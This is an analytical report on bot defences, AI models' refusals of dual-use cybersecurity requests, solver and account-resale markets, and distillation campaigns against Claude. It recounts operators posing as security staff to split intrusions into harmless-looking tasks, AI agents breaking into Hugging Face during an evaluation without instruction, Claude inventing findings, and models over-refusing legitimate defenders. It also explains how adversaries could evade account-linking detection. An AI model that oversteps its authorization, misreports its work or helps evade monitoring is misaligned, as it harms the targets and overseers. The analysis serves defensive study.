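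hCaptcha's claim doesn't really contradict *Broken Gates*, though, because a puzzle can drive away most automated traffic and still admit anyone who pays a solver service. Only two of the seven services offered to solve hCaptcha, and they typically needed about a minute, while the fastest service for reCAPTCHA v2 and Turnstile took 5 to 8 seconds. That extra cost and delay would matter to someone making a million attempts. Also, the post is about hCaptcha's Enterprise product, which adds other detection methods to the puzzles.

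### The people missing from the tests

All the visitors in Roundtable's benchmark were bots, so a gate that rejected every visitor would have come first. Roundtable acknowledges that it didn't measure false rejections. Ousat and colleagues had no human participants either, so they couldn't measure how well the four defences separate people from programs.

This omission also leaves two possible explanations for the account finding. An agent in ordinary Chrome with a new account scored 0.1 on reCAPTCHA v3. If a person in the same set-up would score 0.9, Google can recognise the agent, but an established account overrides that recognition. If the person would also score 0.1, reCAPTCHA is mostly checking for an established account and will reject people who browse privately or have just bought their first computer. To find out which is right, someone would have to test people and agents in the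 same four set-ups.

Roundtable has since published a false-rejection figure in *Invisible, continuous verification*, which reports that its product detected 98.8% of agents and wrongly flagged 0.2% of legitimate users on data held out from the company's own benchmark. At those rates, if one visit in a thousand came from an agent, the product would flag 988 agents and about 2,000 people in a million visits. The error rate could well be higher among a more varied public.

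The closest thing to a figure for ordinary browsing comes from Mozilla's *Firefox’s CAPTCHA Detection*, an undated technical page with statistics from Firefox browsers on standard settings:

- Turnstile ended in success in 98.7% of completed checks.
- reCAPTCHA v2 let people through without a puzzle in 59.5% of the checks they completed, and hCaptcha did so in 54.4%.
- DataDome blocked visitors after up to 66.5% of the puzzles they completed. It shows puzzles only to visitors it already distrusts, and its blocks affected about six page loads in a million.

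Solver services passed Turnstile in every trial, while Firefox users failed it 1.3% of the time. These results give no sign that people pass Turnstile more often than paying customers of a solver service do, though the two groups faced it on different sites. Mozilla also can't confirm that a person was using each browser, and the success rates exclude people who gave up on a check.

False rejections probably aren't spread evenly. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024) looked for contradictions in what a browser reports about itself, such as two details that no real device would have together. The method wrongly flagged a small share of real users, and tests with privacy tools found other cases where it could make mistakes. Someone who hides their browsing history from Google loses some of the evidence that would have earned them a good score.

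### Agents that act for legitimate users

All these tests count an admitted agent as a failure of the defence, which is too simple if the website allows agents. NanoBrowser works in its user's own browser with the user's own account, and it could just as well be paying a bill for that user as trying stolen passwords. reCAPTCHA v3 admitted it because of the account, which is evidence of whose browser it is but not of the visit's purpose.

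Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant from the AI company Perplexity, never reached the bot defences in *Broken Gates* because it declined to fill in or submit the login forms, over concerns about bypassing authentication. Ousat and colleagues rightly treat this as a policy decision and leave Comet out of their comparison. They had given it a username and password for their own site, so in this case the policy blocked a legitimate user.

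The policy may not stop adversaries. hCaptcha gave Comet 18 tasks that resembled common kinds of abuse, and Comet completed 15, some only after the testers asked again. hCaptcha published these tests in October 2025, so Comet may now refuse more of the tasks. The wording of a request and the user's persistence may affect the result as much as the version of Comet does. hCaptcha also says it has seen criminal campaigns that were probably using Comet, though the company has an interest in making agents look dangerous.

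hCaptcha wants legitimate agents to identify themselves, and some can now do so with a cryptographic signature. An operator could then admit customers' agents and treat undeclared ones with more suspicion. But many sites block all agents, so a developer whose agent announces itself may find that it completes fewer of its users' tasks than a competitor's agent that passes for a person.

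## Tests of AI models on requests that defenders and attackers both make

A company that offers an AI model must decide which requests the model should answer, as well as who can use it. Suppose an engineer patches a known flaw in a web server, then tests the patch by sending an input that used to crash the server. An intruder could send the same input to other companies' servers to find which ones still have the flaw. A request for a model to write that input is dual-use.

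No filter can distinguish between two people who send identical text, but requests differ in how much an answer would help an attacker. A model can explain a security flaw without demonstrating it, or demonstrate it without building a tool that takes over the server. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), which the UK AI Security Institute partly funded, argues that refusing by topic is too simple and that developers should judge each request on several dimensions. A company could then refuse only the most dangerous requests, though it would still help some adversaries with the rest.

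### How CyberDualEval grades requests

In November 2026, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, tested whether current models draw this kind of line. They collected 430 tasks, mostly from known flaws in real software, and split each into three phases:

- **Analysis:** the model gets the source code and has to find and explain a flaw.
- **Proof of concept:** the model also gets a description of the flaw and has to demonstrate it in the simplest way, for example by crashing the program.
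- **Exploit:** the model has to use the flaw for an attacker's purpose, such as running commands on the server.

The researchers count every analysis request as safe and every exploit request as risky. Proofs of concept are harder to classify because some only crash a program and others are nearly finished attacks. Three security experts therefore rated each one from 1 to 4 by how little work it would leave for someone who wanted to misuse it. An attacker would still need major new research at level 1, but would only have to change a command or a file path at level 4. Counting levels 1 and 2 as safe gives the benchmark 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

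Pairs of experts gave the same rating only 52.5% of the time, but their ratings were within one level of each other 86.8% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.615. Pairs agreed on whether a proof of concept was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. If experts disagree on roughly one case in six, no classifier can agree with all of them.

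The ratings seem to measure something real. Saebo and colleagues gave two models finished proofs of concept and asked them to develop exploits. At level 4, the proofs of concept raised the first model's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27 tasks and the second's from 21 to 26. At level 3, the first model's successes rose from 14 to 17 out of 24 and the second's from 11 to 18.

The experts had instructions to ignore any purpose the requester might state, so the labels describe the requests rather than the people making them. A model with a perfect score would refuse to write an exploit for a penetration tester, someone a company pays to break into its own systems, and would explain a flaw to an intruder.

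### What the ten models did

Five of the seven closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, refused all 703 risky requests. These were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol. They also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe requests. The proofs of concept show how little most models' refusals depended on risk:

| Model | Refused at levels 1–2 | Refused at levels 3–4 |
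|---|---|---|
| The five closed models above | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 12.8% |
| Three open-weight models | almost none | almost none |

Opus 4.8 refused the safer requests more often than the riskier ones. The largest gap in favor of refusing the riskier requests was only nine percentage points, for GPT-5.6 Terra.

GPT-6 Astra refused 28% of the safe requests. Nearly all of those refusals were for the 157 safer proofs of concept, which make up 27% of the safe requests. It refused only five analysis requests. Opus 5.5, at the other end of the range, also refused about half of the analysis requests, which only ask the model to find and explain a flaw.

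Saebo and colleagues give each model a "refusal quality" score, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. A model that refuses safe and risky requests equally often scores 0. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.724. That is slightly below the 0.733 that a fixed rule would score by allowing all analysis and refusing everything else, without judging any request's risk.

In 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, a filter run by the provider, rather than the model itself, stopped the request or passed it to another model. The benchmark therefore mostly measures where companies have set their filters, and provides little evidence of whether the models could judge risk if the decision were left to them.

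Some filters also acted late. Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens (words or word fragments) before a refusal. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace before the refusal. GPT-6 Astra's filter acted immediately in 863 of 865 cases. Acting immediately avoids leaving half-finished attacks behind, but the decision is then based on none of the work.

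The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each refused at most 10 of the 1,290 requests. On the part of the benchmark with automatic checks, they succeeded at 62 to 68% of safe requests and 59 to 64% of risky ones. If a closed model refuses an adversary, they can switch to one of these models, so the refusal prevents only the additional damage the closed model would have made possible. That additional damage may be considerable for the strongest closed models, but the benchmark can't measure it because their filters blocked all the risky work.

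Each model attempted each phase only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance, but the main pattern is too large to be explained that way.

### When the user explains who they are

Saebo and colleagues tested the kind of explanation an engineer would naturally give after a refusal. Across 50 tasks and five models, they added one of four introductions to each request. The user claimed to be a student with a lab assignment, an engineer on the software's security team, a penetration tester with a client's written permission, or someone running a benchmark.

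Introductions hardly changed how GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash responded. Opus 5.5 accepted 53.4% of safe requests without an introduction and between 37.0% and 50.7% with one. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 54.5% of risky requests without an introduction and between 20.8% and 50.6% with one. The student story had the largest effect on both models. With it, Opus 5.5 accepted 12 fewer of the 73 safe requests, and GPT-5.6 Terra refused 26 fewer of the 77 risky ones. Neither model was better at telling safe requests from risky ones with an introduction.

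An earlier study, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), analysed 2,390 requests that students made while defending computer networks against professional attackers in a US competition. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, with vague answers counted as refusals. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making a system more secure, 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, and none of those about reading logs.

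Students who said they were defenders or had permission were refused more often than the others (21.8% compared with 11.6%). They may have been asking about more sensitive tasks. However, when the researchers reworded the refused requests to remove these claims, the group's refusal rate fell to 13.7%, so the claims themselves probably contributed to the refusals.

Campbell and colleagues see this as a failure and want models to consider authorisation. But anyone can claim to have permission, and by the likelihood-ratio rule, the claim should count in a user's favour only if legitimate users are more likely than adversaries to make it. Adversaries know that the claim sometimes works, while many engineers just ask their question. A model that treats the claim as suspicious may therefore be right on average and still be wrong about every student in the competition. Authorisation would be better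 evidence if the company could check it, as verified-access programmes try to do.

### Low averages and high rates among professionals

Developers often report the share of all requests that a safeguard stops. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes smaller AI systems that screen the inputs and outputs of Anthropic's models. A version built to block information about chemical weapons increased refusals on the company's ordinary chat traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

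*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that evaluates each answer together with the question. A check that takes little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate check. When Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. If adversaries are rare, nearly all of these were false rejections.

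These averages include many people who never ask about anything close to a weapon. If expert chemistry made up 1% of all traffic, a classifier could wrongly stop a quarter of it and add only 0.25 percentage points to the overall rate. Even at the 0.05% rate, a profession that sends one request in a thousand could have half its requests refused.

Some classifiers wrongly block harmless requests much more often when the requests are difficult. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) scores each classifier by subtracting the share of harmless requests it blocks from the share of harmful requests it blocks. One classifier scored 87 percentage points with ordinary harmless requests, but only 22 with deliberately difficult ones. The harmful requests were the same both times, so the whole drop came from blocking more harmless requests. Another classifier's score fell only from 80 to 71.

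In *BioFirewall*'s (2026) biosecurity test, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 82.8% of toxin sequences and 37.6% of harmless ones. If one sequence in a hundred were a toxin, only about 2% of Sonnet's refusals would involve toxins. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only one sequence, a harmless one, because it mistook valid symbols for errors.

Reports about Claude Fable 5 show how much a specialist's experience of a model's safeguards can differ from the average user's. When Anthropic launched the model in June 2026, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw them trigger on about 8% of tasks in a general set. Vals AI, another tester, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, which is compatible with the lower figures for broader sets of requests.

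Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic and narrower classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A weaker model answered the blocked queries, so users lost less than they would have from an outright refusal.

By August, Anthropic had reduced these biology blocks by about 85%. The change mainly helped people with questions about symptoms, lab results or coursework, and healthcare workers got more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. False rejections can therefore fall sharply without helping the specialists who lose the most from them. *Claude Mythos 5.2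 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. The 55% figure doesn't show how much security engineers benefited.

### Refusals as a test of skill

Someone with no other plan will probably give up if a model refuses to provide an attack. A skilled adversary can do part of the work by hand, use ordinary security tools or ask only for help that looks routine. Refusals therefore stop novices more than experts.

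This is partly intentional. Sharma and colleagues were mainly worried about models giving non-experts the abilities of experts. Non-experts can't check technical answers, so they need a model that is reliable on nearly every question. Getting around a safeguard can make a model less reliable. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly in normal use, but only 49% and 32.3% under two methods of evading safeguards. A non-expert would be likely to follow wrong answers that an expert might notice.

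Testers took 27 hours on average to find a method that got past an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers on every target question. Anthropic says outside testers found no such method for Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one. Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every bypass, but it wants each one to take enough time and resources that it can detect the attempt before anyone uses the bypass at scale.

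Legitimate users face the same safeguard. A junior engineer whose request looks suspicious may not know how to reword it and won't spend 27 hours trying, but a professional intruder might spend that long if a successful break-in is worth enough. Such intruders are often better at getting past a refusal than the users the safeguard was meant to let through, so it has to rely on detection against them.

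### Operators who posed as security staff

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes adversaries of this kind. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into the networks of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored it.

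The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

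The group's sustained activity exposed it. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second. A real security firm might well make any one of those requests, but it would be unusual for a firm to test government agencies and banks in several countries at the same time. Monitoring a whole account can therefore reveal an adversary that checks on single requests miss. But monitoring takes time, and some of the intrusions had already succeeded by the time the group was detected. It would probably also work less well against a patient group with one target, whose activity could look much like an ordinary penetration test.

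The campaign still needed people who understood the work, because the operators had to check Claude's results. Anthropic found that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. The only published account comes from Anthropic, which can see how people use Claude but not what else the group used. Anthropic didn't report how often Claude refused before the cover story worked.

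### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into part of the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It got in through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and keys, and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff then tried to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

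The staff first sent the log to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own computers. With its help, they reconstructed the attack in hours, which they say would usually take days.

Hugging Face didn't name the models that blocked its requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. Neither account includes the exact requests or the number blocked, so it's hard to tell whether different wording would have worked. The log's contents alone may have caused the blocks. According to an Anthropic help page, the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files, so material that the user didn't write can trigger them. An investigator who needs the model to analyze attack commands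 can't avoid this by rewording the request.

The attackers faced no such obstacle. When Hugging Face published its account, it didn't know which model they had used. Saebo and colleagues, citing later investigations, say the attackers were OpenAI's own agents, which had broken in during a security evaluation without being instructed to. Nobody was posing as a defender, and the safeguards on public models could not have stopped an agent that its developer was running internally.

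Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that during an incident "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in this complaint. The disclosure is more cautious and says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to have it ready before an attack. A company that hosts AI models can easily do this, but a hospital would have to buy or rent powerful computers and find someone who can use the model under pressure.

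## The trade in solved puzzles and AI accounts, and what rate limits do against it

An adversary who can't pass a gate can often pay someone else to do it. When this help is sold openly, its price is a rough measure of how much the gate adds to the cost of misuse. People have sold CAPTCHA solutions for about twenty years, and a similar trade in accounts for AI models has developed.

### Paid solving in 2010

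In *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues studied the market by submitting puzzles to eight solver services over several months, signing up as workers with two, and interviewing the owner of one, whom they call Mr. E.

The services passed each puzzle to a worker, often in China, India, Bangladesh or Vietnam, who typed in the answer. Employers paid as much as $10 per 1,000 puzzles in 2007, but by 2010 a common rate was $0.75, and some workers earned $0.50. One service published the earnings of its hundred best-paid workers, who averaged $106 a month in December 2009 and $47 a month later, after a cut in bonuses. Customers paid between $1 and $20 per 1,000 puzzles, depending on the service.

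Even the cheap services worked well. Seven of the eight got 86 to 89% of their answers right, and the median answer took 14 seconds. The researchers sent the largest service as many puzzles as they could afford, and it solved between 27 and 41 a second without reaching its limit. They estimated that at least 400 to 500 people were working on their puzzles.

Software that solves puzzles costs almost nothing to run, but it can be expensive to write. Mr. E had tried such programs and called them "a big waste of time". Motoyama and colleagues considered a program that costs $10,000 to write and solves 30% of one kind of puzzle. It would have to make more than 65 million attempts before it cost less than paying people $0.50 per 1,000 puzzles. Websites rarely left a puzzle unchanged for that long. After a report in December 2009 that a program could solve reCAPTCHA's puzzles, the service changed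 them within about six weeks.

People adapted to new puzzles more easily. In December 2009, Microsoft began using a test that asked visitors to pick out the cats from photographs of cats and dogs. Less than six weeks later, one solver service offered to solve these puzzles for $4 per 1,000, twice its usual price. It got 46.5% of the researchers' test puzzles right.

### What a tenth of a cent deters

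At $1 per 1,000, passing a CAPTCHA costs a tenth of a cent. Motoyama and colleagues argue that this can still matter because it cuts into the adversary's profit. They use an estimate that spam advertising medicines earned about $0.00001 per message. At that rate, a spammer who pays $0.001 for the puzzle on a sign-up form has to send 100 messages from the new mailbox to break even, and loses money if the operator closes it sooner. The researchers warn that the revenue figure comes from a single study of a different way of sending spam.

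The researchers conclude that an operator should show everyone a CAPTCHA and save more intrusive checks for visitors who are close to breaking even. Google was already doing something similar, asking for a code sent to a phone only after some sign of heavy use, such as several sign-ups from the same network address. According to the researchers' informal evidence, Gmail accounts used to sell for $8 per 1,000 and then became hard to find at any price.

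A gate can therefore stop some people even when the price of passing it is low. Someone who expects to earn a twentieth of a cent from a comment on an obscure blog won't pay a tenth of a cent to post it. Such people don't show up in sales data because they never buy. Even among buyers, the volume of sales is a poor measure of how many people found the price worth paying. Mr. E had thousands of customers, but five to ten of them generated 75% of his traffic.

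Wages for solving puzzles fell by more than 90% between 2007 and 2010 because employers found cheaper workers and competed with each other. The price of a solution depended mainly on what the cheapest available worker would accept, so a falling price doesn't show that a puzzle has become easier.

Making CAPTCHA solving more expensive, for example by prosecuting the services that sell it, might help. *Cheap CAPTCHA Solving Changes the Security Game*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), argues that a higher price would deter some abuse but also some legitimate outsourcing, and that nobody yet knew which effect was larger. To measure how much its own CAPTCHA deters abuse, which market prices can't show, an operator could leave the CAPTCHA out of a random sample of sign-ups and compare how much abuse follows with and without it.

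### Solver prices in 2026

The seven services that Ousat and colleagues tested on live defences charge between $0.10 and $5.00 per 1,000 solutions, and mostly between $1 and $3. The bottom of the market was $1 in 2010, so prices have changed less than one might expect after sixteen years of progress in AI. But customers now often buy a token that gets them past a checkbox or a background check, instead of a typed word. The services also combine people with software. Ousat and colleagues cite research by Jin and colleagues which found that AI solvers now rival human workers, so Mr. E's objection to software seems out of date.

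Failures raise the effective price, but not by much. If a service charges $5 per 1,000 tokens and succeeds 23% of the time, the average rate against reCAPTCHA v3 in the live tests, a thousand successful visits cost about $22, or roughly two cents each. At the 2010 estimate of revenue, a spammer would have to send about 2,200 messages per mailbox to recover two cents. That could well be too many, but two cents would be negligible to someone trying stolen passwords at a bank.

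Ousat and colleagues also cite a rough estimate by Gao and colleagues that the trade is worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year. At $2 per 1,000 solutions, that would be 2.4 billion to 64 billion solutions a year. Another analysis they cite covers 22 groups that try stolen passwords on many websites. These groups routinely paid for solver services, using them together with connections routed through home internet addresses in 65% of the attacks.

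### Reselling access to Claude

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes the resellers that have emerged as a result, which Chinese developers call "transfer stations". Each one runs a server abroad that receives a customer's request, forwards it to Anthropic through one of the reseller's own accounts, and sends back the answer. Anthropic sees the reseller's account and IP address, but not the customer's.

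The often-repeated claim that this access costs 5 to 10% of the list price comes from Qian's article. Qian reports that usage Anthropic sells for $1 usually costs 1 yuan, which is about 14% of the list price at roughly seven yuan to the dollar. The article also gives 10% as a common price and 5% as an extreme one. These figures come from public discussions among Chinese developers, not a survey of actual sales, and sellers have an interest in making their prices sound low.

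Other reports give stronger evidence for the trade's existence than for the price. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes the same kind of intermediary, along with people who sell whole accounts. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that six of the roughly 30 tenants in a Beijing office building sell access to Claude and similar products, citing one occupant of the building. Some large companies apparently don't need resellers. ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources.

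Resold access costs less than Anthropic's list price, even though getting past the company's restrictions adds to resellers' costs. According to Qian, the sellers save or earn money in other ways. Some split a flat-rate subscription among several customers, use up free credit intended for new users, or pay with stolen cards. Others secretly send requests to a weaker model. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers by the CISPA Helmholtz Center, a German research institute, in which resold access to Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% for the official service.

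Several developers also said publicly that resellers' real profit comes from selling customers' conversations as training data. According to Qian, it is unverified whether resellers do this systematically.

A price of 10% therefore doesn't reflect everything a customer gives up to get past the gate, because the reseller may also take their data or supply a worse product. Somebody planning an intrusion has more reason to hesitate than a student who wants help with homework, since the intruder would be giving an unknown reseller a written record of the plan and couldn't be sure which model had answered. No source shows how often these risks deter adversaries.

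Qian's buyers include professors, students, hobbyists and programmers. Anthropic's rules exclude all of them, but most probably want the same things as customers elsewhere.

### People paid to pass identity checks

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. A reseller facing this check needs a real person with a real document, or a convincing fake. Qian reported in May that recruiters were travelling to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to find people who would complete the check in person. According to a footnote, this is based on informal conversations and desk research. Qian also cites a precedent from Worldcoin, a project that identifies people by their irises, where dealers sold scans from Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30.

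In a more colourful version that spread in November 2026, a user of the Chinese social network RedNote claimed to have ridden a motorbike 1,500 kilometres from Bali to Sumatra, offering villagers cash to pass Claude's identity check so that he could resell the accounts. *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, relays the claim from the Indonesian outlet Tirto.id. An Indonesian blog post, *Promo Saham Gratis, Jasa KYC Claude, dan Risiko Identitas Warga Desa* (Bhyllabus l'énigme, 2026), discusses a similar story from posts on X and notes that neither Anthropic nor the police had confirmed it. The evidence that villagers were recruited is therefore largely the word of someone who says he sells accounts.

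The evidence that sellers offer such accounts is slightly better. Antipov reports that HK01, a Hong Kong news outlet, found advertisements for accounts registered to Indonesians, at 350 to 2,400 yuan depending on the subscription. An advertisement doesn't prove that the seller has the account, and nobody has independently confirmed a completed sale linked to the RedNote post. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) reports a similar trade in Russia that uses documents from citizens of other former Soviet countries, but its source is a Telegram channel.

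If the advertised prices are real, the cheapest account costs about $50, which would buy between 10,000 and 500,000 CAPTCHA solutions at 2026 prices. An identity check therefore seems to cost much more to get past than a CAPTCHA, although part of the account's price pays for the subscription. The subscription matters most for the accounts at the top of the range, which sell for 2,400 yuan (about $340), because Anthropic's own top plan costs $200 a month. The sellers don't guarantee that Anthropic won't ban the account later, which raises the effective price.

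Antipov also gives figures from Persona, the company that runs the checks for Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, Persona analysed more than 27 million selfies that it had rejected as fraudulent across all its clients, and 76.5% of these attempts involved no AI-generated images. The figures can't show how common recruitment is, because they cover only rejected selfies, and a paid villager who holds up their own ID next to their own face might well pass.

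### The distillation campaigns

The buyers with the largest known orders wanted training data for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. AI companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts, in violation of Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions.

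A fourth accusation followed in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, for a campaign that ran from 22 April to 5 June. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the campaign concentrated on software engineering and on tasks in which a model plans and acts by itself.

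| Accused company | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not published | unknown |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | hundreds | at least 3,400 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | not published | unknown |
| The three together | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
| Alibaba affiliates | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | about 1,150 |

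Alibaba did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment on the letter, and Anthropic's February post includes no reply from the other three companies. Nearly everything known about the campaigns therefore comes from Anthropic, which competes with all four companies and cites the campaigns as a reason for stricter chip export controls. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same activity, but outsiders can't check this without the account records.

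### Why a limit per account may not notice

An average of 670 exchanges per account is very little. An account could make that many in two days under the 500-a-day limit from the earlier example, and an engineer who uses Claude 200 times a day would reach 670 in four days. Anthropic hasn't published how long the first three campaigns lasted, but if they lasted three months, the average would be about seven exchanges a day.

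The Alibaba campaign lasted 45 days, which gives a better estimate of about 26 exchanges a day for the average account. Even a limit of 50 a day, which is too low for the engineer, would not have affected the average account.

Activity per account varied around these averages. Moonshot's campaign used only hundreds of accounts, so each must have made thousands of exchanges. Account networks also replace banned accounts, so not all 24,000 were necessarily active at once. The accounts may also have been busier than these figures indicate. One network of more than 20,000 accounts belonged to a commercial reseller that mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers, and the 16 million exchanges don't seem to include the latter.

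If each account had been limited to 500 exchanges a day, the Alibaba campaign would have needed only 1,280 accounts for its 640,000 daily exchanges. It used almost twenty times as many, so a limit of this size wouldn't have held it back. The operators may have wanted each account to look ordinary, or to have spares in case of bans. They may also have bought access from resellers who already had the accounts.

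Cost probably wouldn't have held them back either. At $50 each, the lowest price in the Indonesian advertisements, 25,000 accounts would have cost $1.25 million, or about four cents per exchange, which a company of Alibaba's size could easily pay. But finding 25,000 people who will lend their faces and documents is harder than finding the money, and a sudden order on that scale would push the price up. The Gmail accounts became hard to buy at any price, which suggests that a check can work by limiting supply even when buyers are rich.

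### What gave the campaigns away

Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and sent requests at coordinated times. Request metadata matched particular researchers at DeepSeek and the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

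The prompts were also repetitive. In Anthropic's example, the sender asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Any customer might write this, but variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Repetition alone isn't suspicious, because a company that sells a contract-checking app may send Claude the same instructions with every contract. But such a company would normally use its own account and have no reason to spread the work over hundreds.

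This kind of detection works better against large projects than small ones. In a simple model, any two accounts in a network have a one in 10,000 chance of sharing a trace the operator can see, such as a payment card. A network of 20,000 accounts contains about 200 million pairs, so the operator can expect about 20,000 links, an average of two per account. If the links fall at random, roughly 80% of the accounts will form a single cluster, and an operator who finds one account in it can follow the links to the others.

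In the earlier example, the 67 accounts that would supply a million exchanges in a month make up only 2,211 pairs, and there is an 80% chance that none of these pairs has a link. A project small enough for one account has no pairs.

Besides adding to an adversary's costs, a rate limit may force them to leave more traces, even if it is too loose to stop their project. If the operator halves the limit, an adversary who was using each account to the full needs twice as many accounts, which gives the operator about four times as many pairs it might be able to link.

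The adversary can respond by keeping groups of accounts apart. Ten networks of 2,000 accounts, with separate cards, addresses and software, would average only 0.2 links per account and form no large cluster. This takes more work, and the adversary must also avoid sending the same prompts from different groups, which would reveal the connection. That may be difficult in a project that needs millions of similar answers.

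Legitimate users share traces too. If a service has ten million legitimate users, and any two have a one in a billion chance of sharing a suspicious trace, about 50,000 innocent pairs will be linked. Most of these pairs won't be linked to any other account, so the operator can avoid many false rejections by acting only on large clusters. But some large clusters are also innocent, such as 300 students in a university course who use the same network and send Claude the same assignment.

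Detection would be harder still if a company bought its training data from resellers instead of collecting it. The conversations would come from real developers working on real problems, so there would be no repeated prompts to find. Qian describes collections of Claude's answers that circulate openly without a clear source, though this doesn't show that any of the accused companies bought such data.

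### Small projects inside large networks

Resellers also make small projects harder to see. If an adversary sends 40 requests through a reseller that assigns each one at random to one of 20,000 accounts, there is a 96% chance that no account receives more than one. Anthropic would then see each request in a different account, among other customers' homework and programming questions. Monitoring one account over time can expose an intrusion whose individual steps look harmless, but it would reveal very little here.

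Real resellers may not assign requests this way. Switching accounts partway through a long task is expensive because the model must reprocess the earlier material at full price, so a reseller has some reason to keep a customer on the same account for a while. An operator can also compare the content of requests across accounts. Qian mentions Clio, an Anthropic system that does this and once uncovered a group of automated accounts producing search-engine spam. Spam is repetitive, so it is probably easier to catch this way than 40 different questions about one hospital's network, which might have little in common except the hospital.

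The best chance of stopping such an adversary may be to find the reseller, whose thousands of accounts leave many more traces than any one customer does. Banning the whole network cuts off everyone who relied on it, including people Anthropic never noticed. But Qian reports that suppliers can set up a replacement within hours, and someone with 40 questions to ask can usually wait that long.

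## Verified access to restricted AI models

Anyone can claim in a prompt to work in security, so a company can instead check a passport, an employer or a professional certificate, and limit its models' most dangerous capabilities to people who pass. OpenAI and Anthropic both began restricting cybersecurity models this way in 2026, though they initially planned to admit very different numbers of people.

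### The case for checking who is asking

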